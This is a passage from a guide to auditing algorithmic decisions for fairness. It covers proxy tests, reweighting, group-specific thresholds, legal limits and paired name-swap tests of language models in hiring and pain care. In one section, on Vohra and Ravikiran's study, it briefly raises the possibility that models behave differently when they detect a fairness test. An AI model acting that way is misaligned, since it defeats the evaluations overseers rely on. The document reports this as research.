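**Removing a feature.** The developer deletes a suspected proxy, retrains the model and checks whether the gap changes. This test is easy to explain to a manager, but the model may recover the same information from other inputs, as it may when the developer deletes the protected characteristic itself. Deleting all the suspected proxies together is a better test.

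**Comparing people who are alike on relevant inputs.** Suppose hiring software gives women an average score of 58 and men 66.

| Experience | Women | Women's average score | Men | Men's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 600 | 50 | 300 | 52 |
| 5 years or more | 400 | 70 | 700 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 58 | 1,000 | 66 |

Women score only 2 points lower than men with similar experience, so differences in experience account for 6 of the 8 points and leave 2 unexplained. A table like this no longer works with dozens of inputs, because few people are alike on all of them. Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, includes a method for such cases called CONDOR. It estimates and removes the part of the ranking that the relevant inputs can explain, does the same for the protected characteristic, and tests whether what remains of the two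 is related. The auditor needs the inputs, the groups and the final ranking, but not the formula behind it.

The result depends on which inputs the auditor treats as relevant. If a company persuades the auditor that postcode is relevant to the job, the result will not show any discrimination by postcode. The remaining 2 points could also reflect a relevant skill that nobody recorded, so they are a reason to investigate but do not prove unequal treatment.

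**Testing whether explanations reveal the group.** Shapley values divide a score among the inputs. If the average score is 50 and an applicant gets 64, experience might contribute +20 and a career break −6. Each contribution is the average change in the score when that input is added, across all possible orders of adding the inputs. The Equal Treatment Inspector, another method in the thesis, trains a second model to predict a person's group from these contributions alone.

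This method can detect a problem even when selection rates are equal. A model might add 5 points to women's scores through one input and subtract 5 through another. The effects would cancel out on average, but individual women would still gain or lose depending on which input applied to them. The thesis treats any better-than-chance prediction as proof that the model treats groups differently. In a sense it does, but this doesn't establish that the treatment is unfair. In the table above, experience would contribute more to men's scores on average, so the second model could probably predict people's sex even if experience were essential to the job and nothing else were wrong with the software.

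Comparing similar people is usually the most practical way to audit a closed system from outside. A developer who can inspect the model should also check the explanations, because CONDOR could overlook effects that cancel out. Removing features is most useful afterwards, to confirm a suspicion about particular inputs.

### When a proxy is also a good predictor

An input can reveal a person's group and still contain information needed for the decision. Suppose 100 women apply for a technical job after a long career break. Forty have taken a retraining course, and 36 of them can do the job. Of the other 60, 9 can. The software selects anyone with more than a 50% chance of being able to do the job.

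| | Women selected | Qualified women rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Software knows who took the course | 40 | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Software does not know | 0 | 45 of 45 (100%) |

If almost everyone on the course is a woman, a test for proxies will flag course attendance. Removing it would make things much worse, because the software would then give all 100 women the same 45% chance of being qualified and reject them all. An assessor should therefore measure error rates with and without a suspected proxy before recommending its removal.

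Causal diagrams help the assessor decide which uses of an input are acceptable. The assessor draws an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects, then follows every path from the protected characteristic to the decision. In the hiring example, one path might run from sex to caring for children, to a career break, to outdated skills, to a lower score. Another might run from sex to a career break and directly to a lower score, because past managers disliked hiring mothers. Both paths pass through the career break on the CV. The employer may be able to defend the first if the job needs those skills, but it can't defend the second.

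Once the organisation has judged each path, the assessor estimates how much of the gap passes through the unacceptable ones. For example, the assessor could use a skills test to check whether the system scores applicants with career breaks lower than equally skilled applicants without them. If it does, outdated skills can't fully explain the lower scores.

The diagram rests on assumptions that the data often can't confirm. People may also disagree about whether a path is acceptable. In the Berkeley admissions case, women were more likely than men to apply to competitive departments. Someone who sees this as a free choice will compare applicants within departments, while someone who thinks schools steered girls away from certain subjects may consider the path unfair. The assessor should publish the diagram so that others can challenge it.

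### Matching symptoms to causes

A gap often has several causes, and they can offset each other. Suppose poor inputs raise group B's error by 5 points, while an overly simple model raises group A's by the same amount, so the overall gap is zero. If the developer switches to a better model, group A's error falls and a 5-point gap appears, although nobody is worse off. It therefore makes sense to run all feasible tests even when the first one finds a cause, and to repeat them after every repair.

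| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is large only near the threshold in use | Threshold | Repeat the sweep on new cases |
| At every threshold, one group has more false positives and fewer false negatives | Scores that are too high for the group, or a real difference in risk | Check calibration for each group |
| At every threshold, one group has more of both errors | Too little data, poor inputs or an unsuitable model | Plot error curves |
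| The group's error keeps falling as its sample grows | Too few examples | Retrain on different samples and see whether predictions for the same people change |
| The error curve is flat, but a more flexible model does better | Model too simple | Compare the models on new cases |
| The error curve is flat for every type of model | Missing inputs or inconsistent labels | Collect a new input, and relabel a sample |
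| People alike on relevant inputs get different scores | Proxy features or an unrecorded relevant input | Remove suspected proxies together and retrain |
| Selection rates are equal, but explanations reveal the group | Effects that cancel out, or a legitimate input that differs between groups | Compare each input's contribution by group and check its relevance |
| The gap shrinks when reviewers relabel cases without knowing the group | Faulty labels | Relabel a second random sample |

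## Reducing a gap, with and without retraining

Once the assessor has traced a gap to its likely cause, the organisation can choose a repair. For each cause, the table lists the first repair to try and that repair's drawbacks.

| Cause | Repair to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or stand-in label | Define a better label and retrain | New records, and often months of waiting for outcomes |
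| Too few examples of a group | Collect more, and give the existing ones more weight in the meantime | Data collection; unstable predictions if a few people count heavily |
| Inputs that predict poorly for a group | Record something new | Fees, longer forms and more personal data |
| Unsuitable model | Train other types of model | Computing and testing time |
| Proxy features irrelevant to the decision | Remove them together and retrain | Some accuracy, if they also helped prediction |
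| Badly placed threshold | Move it for everyone | More errors of the opposite kind |
| Unknown, or outside the organisation's control | Human review, milder consequences or no system | Staff time; the loss of whatever the system did well |

### Reweighting and fairness constraints

A developer who controls training can make some examples count more than others. One common scheme is to choose weights that remove the link between group and label. In the loan example, 700 of the 2,000 applicants would repay, which would be 350 per group if repayment were unrelated to group. Group B has only 200 applicants who would repay, so each counts as 350 / 200 = 1.75 people, and each of the group's 800 who would not repay counts as 650 / 800 = 0.81. Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare model.

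Reweighting takes little work and can be used with most types of model. But these weights make both groups appear to repay equally often in the training data. That makes sense if the records understate how reliably group B repays. If the records are correct, the new scores will be too high for group B and too low for group A.

The other main approach adds a fairness constraint to the training objective. Instead of minimising error alone, the computer minimises

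error + penalty × gap between groups

If one model has an error of 15% and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error of 16% and a gap of 4 points, the penalty determines which has the lower total of error plus penalty times gap. The first does with a penalty of 0.1 (16.2 against 16.4), and the second does with a penalty of 0.2 (16.8 against 17.4). By setting the penalty, the developer decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Training requires data on group membership, but the finished model can make decisions without it.

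Results vary. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) report in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the National Fair Housing Alliance, where most of them work, used a related method on mortgage models and reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% with no loss of accuracy. But *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, cites research in which leading methods of this kind did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

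### Searching for an equally accurate but less discriminatory model

A developer can also retrain a model many times with no fairness objective and keep the version with the smallest gap. Training usually involves chance, such as in the selection and order of the training records, so two runs can produce models that make the same number of mistakes but about different people. If each model is wrong about 300 of 2,000 applicants, one may make 150 mistakes in each of two groups while the other makes 200 in one group and 100 in the other.

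Such models matter in American disparate-impact cases, where a claimant can win by proving that an equally effective alternative does less harm. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) studies 15 American legal actions and lists the search for such alternatives among five problems that need more research. Sceptics in the lending industry object that a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be better.

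Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping. The developer first decides how much improvement would justify the cost of training one more model. After each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the average improvement from the next one:

expected improvement ≤ smallest gap so far × highest plausible chance that the next model beats it

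The gap can't fall below zero, so no improvement can exceed the smallest gap so far. The chance of beating that gap shrinks as the search goes on. Before anyone sees the results, the 101st model has about a 1% chance of beating the first 100. Hays and colleagues use a more cautious 7.4%, which allows for an unlucky run and gives 95% confidence no matter when the developer stops. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points, the next model will reduce it by at most 0.74 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit is about 0.1 points.

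They tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, using three types of model and training sets drawn from samples of 3,000 people. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, training another typically reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point. Following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary, but the extra cost was negligible at $0.00004 per model.

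Lenders often train models on hundreds of thousands of records or more. Hays and colleagues expect models to differ less from one another at that scale, so a lender might gain less from retraining and pay more for it. The smallest gap found in a long search is also partly due to luck, so the developer should measure it again on new data. Samad and colleagues also suggest comparing different types of model, which takes little extra work.

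A claimant rarely has the data or computing power to search this way. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, offer a method that needs as few as seven small models, trained on a sample of the defendant's data. The claimant records each model's error and gap, fits a curve showing the lowest error achievable at each gap, and extends the curve to a model of the defendant's size. If the defendant's model has a much higher error than the curve predicts for its gap, a better alternative probably exists. So far they have tried the method only on simulated data. A court may also want to see an actual alternative model.

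### Different thresholds for different groups

An organisation that can't retrain a model can still change how it turns scores into decisions. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold.

Say the bank uses a threshold of 60 for everyone. In group A, it approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. In group B, it approves 60% and 10%, respectively. The bank wants group B's rates to match group A's.

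| Rule for group B | Approved, of 200 who would repay | Approved, of 800 who would not | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60 | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 200 |
| Threshold of 50 | 168 (84%) | 176 (22%) | 344 |
| Everyone above 60, and five in six of those scoring 50 to 60 | 160 (80%) | 160 (20%) | 320 |

A threshold of 50 goes slightly too far. The bank therefore approves everyone above 60 and holds a lottery for those between 50 and 60. The share p who should win it follows from

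60% + p × (84% − 60%) = 80%, so p = 20 / 24 = five in six

The bank makes 120 more loans in group B than it would with a threshold of 60. Of these, 40 go to people who would repay and 80 to people who would default. The bank profits from the change only if a repaid loan earns more than twice what a default costs.

The lottery is necessary only because the bank wants to equalise both error rates. The bank could equalise the false negative rate alone with a fixed threshold of, say, 52. This might approve the same 80% of creditworthy applicants but only 18% of the others, because it approves only the higher-scoring applicants within the band.

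A lottery is also hard to defend to individual applicants. Someone in group B who scores 51 has the same chance as someone who scores 59, while a member of group A who scores 55 has no chance. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) criticises the method for these differences.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would keep under different fairness criteria. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equalising false negative rates kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds reduced profit because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the scores worked worst. It also made it slightly harder for creditworthy people of every race to get a loan. They recommend adjusting thresholds only when better inputs and more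 data are no longer an option.

### How well group-specific thresholds work

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested many researchers' assumption that a method this simple must be worse than building fairness into training. The study used about 11,000 models, mostly on US census data. A fairness method can look good simply because it starts from a more accurate model, so Cruz and Hardt first gave every model the thresholds that made it most accurate, ignoring fairness. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to reduce the gap in error rates.

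At every size of gap, that model was at least as accurate as any of the others, within the margin of error. One of the leading retraining methods also took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. This is strong evidence for using thresholds when the aim is equal error rates and the data are tabular, though the study did not cover images or text. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method, so such methods can still be worth trying as a source of better scores.

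*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied Fairlearn's threshold software to data on lending, criminal justice, health care and other fields. The software reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases where selection rates originally differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where they differed by less than 5. In the five large-gap cases where it failed, it succeeded when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data that the model had not seen in training. The software also makes some decisions at random, so identical runs gave different results until Narla used the same random numbers each time. A bank using it should record each random draw in case an applicant asks for an explanation.

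In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied the position of a college that buys software it can't inspect. They used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario and a model that predicts which students will complete their courses. They tried six repairs that leave the model unchanged. The repairs moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of the repairs treated small groups as disadvantaged, and so favoured groups that were already doing well.

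Intersectional groups need a separate check. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports experiments in which adjusting a model's outputs reduced accuracy in the worst-off intersectional group by 13.3 points on average, but by only 3.2 points when positive and negative cases counted equally. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) found that combining retraining with thresholds usually gave results between those of the two methods used alone, so the combination seldom beats the better one.

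### Where group-specific thresholds are unlawful

Congress banned this repair in American employment in 1991. Section 703(l) of Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. At the time, state employment agencies were ranking applicants' aptitude test scores against those of others of the same race. The ban applies even when an employer wants to correct a flaw in the test. An employer might argue that CV-scoring software is not a test, but would still risk a disparate treatment claim.

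American lending law has no such specific ban, but it prohibits disparate treatment. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) warns that separate thresholds often violate that prohibition, and proposes a method that uses one threshold for everyone. Chien and colleagues describe a wider disagreement among legal scholars. Some consider any race-aware system unlawful, while others accept one with proper safeguards. Using race to test a model is much easier to defend than using it to decide someone's application.

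Under certain conditions, an employer in the United Kingdom may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified candidate from outside it. A lower pass mark for one group would normally go beyond what the law allows. In medicine, however, doctors routinely use different thresholds for different groups, such as a lower haemoglobin level for diagnosing anaemia in women than in men.

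Even where the law allows a separate threshold for each group, the organisation has to know every applicant's group when it decides, and inferring it from other data is too unreliable.

### A new common threshold, better inputs or a better label

The bank has other options, most of which do not require knowing an applicant's group. The table compares them using invented results.

| Repair | Creditworthy applicants refused, group A | Creditworthy applicants refused, group B | Loans to people who would not repay |
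|---|---|---|---|
| No change: threshold of 60 for everyone | 20% | 40% | 180 |
| Lottery for group B between 50 and 60 | 20% | 20% | 260 |
| Threshold of 50 for everyone | 8% | 16% | 356 |
| Rent records for applicants with little credit history | 20% | 20% | 180 |
| Higher threshold for group A only | 40% | 40% | 120 |

**A common threshold.** Lowering the threshold to 50 for everyone reduces the gap from 20 points to 8, and creditworthy applicants in both groups benefit. But defaults almost double, and the bank makes 984 loans instead of 700, which it can't do if it has money for only 700. In the United States, changing a common threshold specifically to alter the racial balance also carries some legal risk.

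**Better inputs.** In the table, most applicants with little credit history belong to group B, and adding their rent records makes the score a more accurate predictor of repayment. The bank approves as many creditworthy people as with the lottery, but has 80 fewer defaults. If each default costs $2,000, that saves $160,000, so the bank could spend up to $160 on each of group B's 1,000 applicants without doing worse than with the lottery. The bank should run a small trial first.

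**A better label.** An organisation with a faulty label should replace it before trying any other repair. An employer that relies on managers' ratings could have staff complete a sample task and ask assessors to mark it without knowing who did it. Marking 1,000 samples at half an hour each would take 500 hours. The new model may look less accurate when tested against the old label, as the health-care software did when researchers trained it to predict illness instead of spending. The organisation should not reject the new model for that reason, because the old label is a faulty standard to test it against.

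### The levelling-down objection

The last row of the table shows the false negative rates equalised by refusing another 100 creditworthy people in group A, which benefits nobody in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that fairness methods often cause it because they measure only the difference between groups.

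Mittelstadt and colleagues object to "levelling down", which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. If a scan finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, a hospital could close the gap by missing more cancers in the first group. They argue that doing so causes needless harm, shows no real concern for disadvantaged people and fails to achieve the aims of equality law. They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

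Reducing a gap can make one group worse off even if nobody intends it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a proof that the best way to equalise precision can be to select people in one group who score below an upper limit, instead of those who score above a minimum. A lender following such a rule would turn away that group's most reliable borrowers to bring its precision down to the other group's level.

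Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead. If the bank has to approve at least 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group, raising group A's threshold no longer counts as a solution. *OxonFair* presents software for setting such minimum rates.

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a claim by the US Justice Department that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated. It agreed to make the people who see each advertisement more like the people eligible to see it. For instance, if men account for 50% of the eligible audience's views but 40% of the advertisement's, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced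 the differences, but fewer people saw each advertisement for the same money. The settlement also counts views instead of people, so showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same users can improve the figures.

Imana and colleagues then tried a different way of dividing each advertisement's budget. Their method reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did and cost advertisers less, so the loss was avoidable.

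One reply to the objection is that some losses are unavoidable. If an employer has 100 interview places and gives ten more to women, ten fewer go to men. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these losses from those caused by the fairness method. The distinction is sound, and it limits the objection to cases where one group loses and nobody gains.

Hardt and colleagues offer a different defence, which is that under equalised odds a lender loses money when it predicts badly for any group, and so has a reason to collect better data. This could justify a temporary loss, but only if the lender actually improves its predictions, and creditworthy applicants bear part of that loss in the meantime. Equalising something else doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that equalising the share of each group that reaches an acceptable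 standard of living could still lower that share in every group. An assessor should therefore compare each group's rates before and after a repair, as well as the gap between them.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Instead of holding a lottery between 50 and 60, the bank could ask staff to decide those cases. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes "reject-option" methods, which automatically change some decisions in this uncertain band to reduce the gap. If they favour one group, they raise the same legal questions as separate thresholds. Having staff review everyone in the band avoids those questions.

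In the bank's example, the band contains 140 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 144 from group B, of whom 48 would. If reviewers approve five in six of the creditworthy applicants and a quarter of the others, the bank approves 90% of all creditworthy applicants in group A and 80% in group B, which halves the gap to 10 points. It makes 90 more good loans and 44 more bad ones. But reviewers can do this only if they get information the model didn't have, perhaps by phoning the applicant. If they see only the same file and score, they may do no better than the lottery.

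*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends letting models abstain when they are uncertain, but a model can be confidently wrong about a group it serves badly, and a reviewer never sees those mistakes. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that abstaining often raised average accuracy while widening the gap between groups.

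Evidence is mixed on whether human review of a model's scores reduces a gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied staff who used a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between investigation rates for Black and white children, but the staff's decisions reduced it to 9. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode a recommendation against money bail more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Doctors who reviewed the health-care scores made little difference to the share of Black patients who got help.

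An organisation can't assume that adding a human reviewer will make its decisions fairer. It should record the software's score, the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome, and compare error rates with and without review. Reviewers also need enough time for each case and the authority to disagree with the software.

### Milder consequences or no system

A false positive does less harm if the action that follows it is less severe. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 40 of 1,000 honest claimants born abroad and 15 of 1,000 born in the country. If the benefits office suspends payments for 30 days after each flag, the two groups lose 1,200 and 450 days of benefit. If the office keeps paying until an investigator finds evidence of fraud, neither group loses any. The gap in flags remains, and the office will pay some fraudulent claims for longer.

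An organisation may be tempted to flag more people when the consequences are milder, so it should limit the number in advance. Even an offer of help can do harm. McConvey and colleagues warn that students wrongly flagged as likely to drop out may feel stigmatised and take up advisers' time that other students need.

Sometimes the best choice is not to use the system. This is likely if nobody can find a credible label, if the gap exceeds the agreed tolerance after every practical repair, or if the supplier won't provide the information needed to investigate. The organisation should still compare the system with whatever would replace it, whether that is staff deciding unaided or another method. A benefits office could check a random sample of claims, which gives every claimant the same chance of investigation but finds less fraud than a good model would. A college with enough advisers could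 contact every first-year student.

A buyer can reject a system much more easily before signing a contract. The contract can require the supplier to provide scores for testing, disclose the label and inputs, and repair any gap above a stated size, and it can let the buyer cancel if the repair fails.

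## Assessing language models that judge people

Some employers and clinics use a general language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead of a model built for the decision. A recruiter gives it a CV and a job advertisement and asks whether to interview the applicant, or a doctor gives it a patient's notes and asks for advice. A fairness assessment has the same purpose here, but several of the usual methods no longer work.

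A language model has no task-specific training set for an assessor to inspect, because the developer trained it on a huge amount of general text. The employer also can't remove a suspected proxy feature and retrain the model. The model's answers vary with the wording of the request, and sometimes differ when someone sends the same request twice. Often nobody has recorded which applicants would have done the job well, so the assessor can't calculate error rates.

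The assessor has to test a whole configuration, meaning the model, its settings, the prompt (the instructions and text it receives) and the rule that turns its answer into a decision. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 configurations the same 50 cases. When the patient was a White man, the share of answers recommending the higher dose of an opioid painkiller ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. With differences that large, finding no bias in one configuration is weak evidence that another is unbiased.

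### The paired test

The main method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications that were identical except for the name. For a language model, it works like this:

1. Collect files typical of the people the system will judge, and remove anything that reveals their group.
2. Make two copies of each file and change one cue, such as the name.
3. Send each copy separately, with the prompt and settings the organisation uses. Include many files and several names per group.
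4. Send some copies more than once, to measure how often the answer changes when the file doesn't.
5. Count the pairs in which the two copies got different decisions, and calculate the gap and its confidence interval.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs of applicants. The model advanced only the applicant with a White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with a Black-sounding name in 443. The other pairs don't affect the gap.

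gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

standard error = √(953 + 443 − (953 − 443)² / 24,024) / 24,024 = 0.155 points

95% interval = 2.12 ± 1.96 × 0.155 = about 1.8 to 2.4 points

The two files in each pair are otherwise identical, so the cue must have caused any gap too large to be chance. The test doesn't require labels for how qualified the applicants are, because both applicants in a pair have the same qualifications.

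But a paired test can't detect unequal accuracy. Suppose a model underrates engineering degrees from Nigerian universities. Changing the name on a Nigerian graduate's CV leaves the degree in place, so the model wrongly rejects both copies and the measured gap is zero. The test also misses any disadvantage that comes from real differences between files, such as career breaks.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and contact details from about 10,000 real applications and had nine language models score them. They counted a score at or above the median as selection. For eight of the nine models, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group was below 0.80. Swapping names could not have revealed these gaps, because the models never saw the names.

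The gaps may reflect proxy features or relevant differences in experience. Error rates by group would help to distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't report them. The researchers also work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model did best in the comparison, with a ratio of 0.96.

### Fourteen models and one hiring prompt

Gao and colleagues ran the same paired test on 14 models from eight developers. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, using names from earlier field experiments. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They turned off written reasoning in models that had it and set each model to give its most likely answer.

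Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no detectable gap. Of all 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results disappear after a correction for testing many models. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points, and gaps that favour women or Black-sounding names are also unequal treatment.

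Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained models to avoid prejudice and have since improved. The OpenAI figures fit this explanation, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the evidence for a general reversal is weak. Release date can't be the whole explanation. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while its much larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had almost none.

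An average gap can also hide how often a name changes the decision. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two applicants got different decisions in 3,643 pairs (15%), although the gap was only 3 points. Most of those differences cancelled out between the groups, but an applicant who lost an interview because of their name was still harmed.

The study covers one prompt, one type of cue and one answer format. An employer that asks for a score out of 100, or lets the model reason before answering, can't assume it would get the same result.

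### A preregistered study with no clear gap

Research on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but placed some of them lower when ranking them side by side. To check this finding, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). They chose their main test before collecting data. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people.

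None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, though the difference between those two effects could be due to chance.

A study that finds no gap should show that it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell one of 0.10 from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large gaps but weak evidence against small ones.

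They also found that the results of obvious tests are hard to interpret. When four files differed only in the name or only in a hobby, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked what the request was for, the models said 89% of the time that it was a test of fairness or bias. Equal rankings in such a test could mean that a model has no preference, that it behaves differently when it detects a test, or that it ranked the files equal because they were otherwise the same.

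Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by giving the four applicants files of different quality. They rotated the names so that each group had each quality of file equally often. Only 2% of the models' open-ended answers then described the request as a fairness test.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues less than the headlines suggest. In hiring, their models' yes-or-no decisions differed between Black- and White-sounding names by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Many of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in newer models were also below 1 point, and detecting them took thousands of pairs per model. Both teams tested the Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black-sounding names by about 1 point in Gao and colleagues' larger study. Vohra and Ravikiran's average over five models doesn't rule out a similar gap in one of them.

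### How the cue changes the result

Both studies used only names as demographic cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with three others: dialect, earlier conversations with the user, and a direct statement of race or sex. In 14.8 million prompts, users asked three models whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law.

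In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, by more than chance would explain. A test with a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. These figures measure how inconsistent the cues are rather than how often a test is wrong, because the majority isn't necessarily right and some of the gaps were tiny. The prompts also came from people seeking advice for themselves, and a model may respond differently to a cue in a file about someone else.

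Some cues may have little effect because the model often fails to infer the user's group from them. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99% of users described as Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the list of names. An assessor who finds no gap with names should run the same check.

Other cues change more about a request than the user's apparent group. Rewriting a request in African American English, for example, also alters its grammar and reading level. One model, OLMo2-7B, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of any other model tested.

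*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a candidate's name from the effect of the résumé's wording. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. But the versions also described candidates differently, for example calling men "decisive" and women "empathetic". In a second experiment on 300 résumés, the researchers paired some male names with the female wording and some female names with the male wording. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter.

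| Model | Effect of a male name, title and pronouns | Effect of typically male wording | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (could be chance) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

A name-swap test would have found no gender gap in GPT-4o-mini, although the model estimates lower salaries for people described in typically female terms. If women's real CVs and references contain more of those terms, the wording is a proxy feature for gender. Keita and colleagues did not ask about actual vacancies, so the results don't show what any employer would pay. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent across models.

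The choice of question can matter as much as the cue. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models from around 2023 were generally more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but most offered her less money. Someone who tested only hiring would have concluded that women had the advantage.

### Race, sex and pain treatment

American doctors tend to treat pain less in patients from ethnic minorities than in White patients, and a model that learned from medical texts could do the same. Young and Matthews gave models cases in which the patient had one of eight identities, each combining one of four races with one of two sexes. They either stated the identity or signalled it through the patient's name. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, running some models both with and without written reasoning.

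None of the study's 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. A less strict correction within each configuration left six significant differences, all showing higher pain ratings or more opioid treatment for Black patients. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the data excluded differences of more than about a quarter of a point in pain ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid offers, the data excluded only differences above 16 percentage points, so a gap large enough to matter to patients is still possible. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered an opioid almost every time, so they could hardly show a gap. The researchers did not preregister the study.

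Their checks are useful for any paired test. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than resending the same prompt did, typically by half a percentage point. Without that baseline, every changed answer would have looked like bias. Gemma 3 12B seemed to give White men slightly lower pain ratings than everyone else, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and it almost vanished when Todd Walsh was the comparison.

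A pilot version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Their ratings therefore couldn't show a gap, so Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating from the cases. A hospital whose notes contain patients' ratings should keep them in its test cases, because its system will receive them in use, but it shouldn't expect the result to hold for notes without them.

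### Testing the system in the form people use it

These disagreements are a reason to make the test as close to the real use as possible. The assessor should use several names per group and at least one other cue that appears in real files, such as a college, a club or a style of writing. The assessor should also report the result for each cue separately, because averaging them could hide gaps that run in opposite directions.

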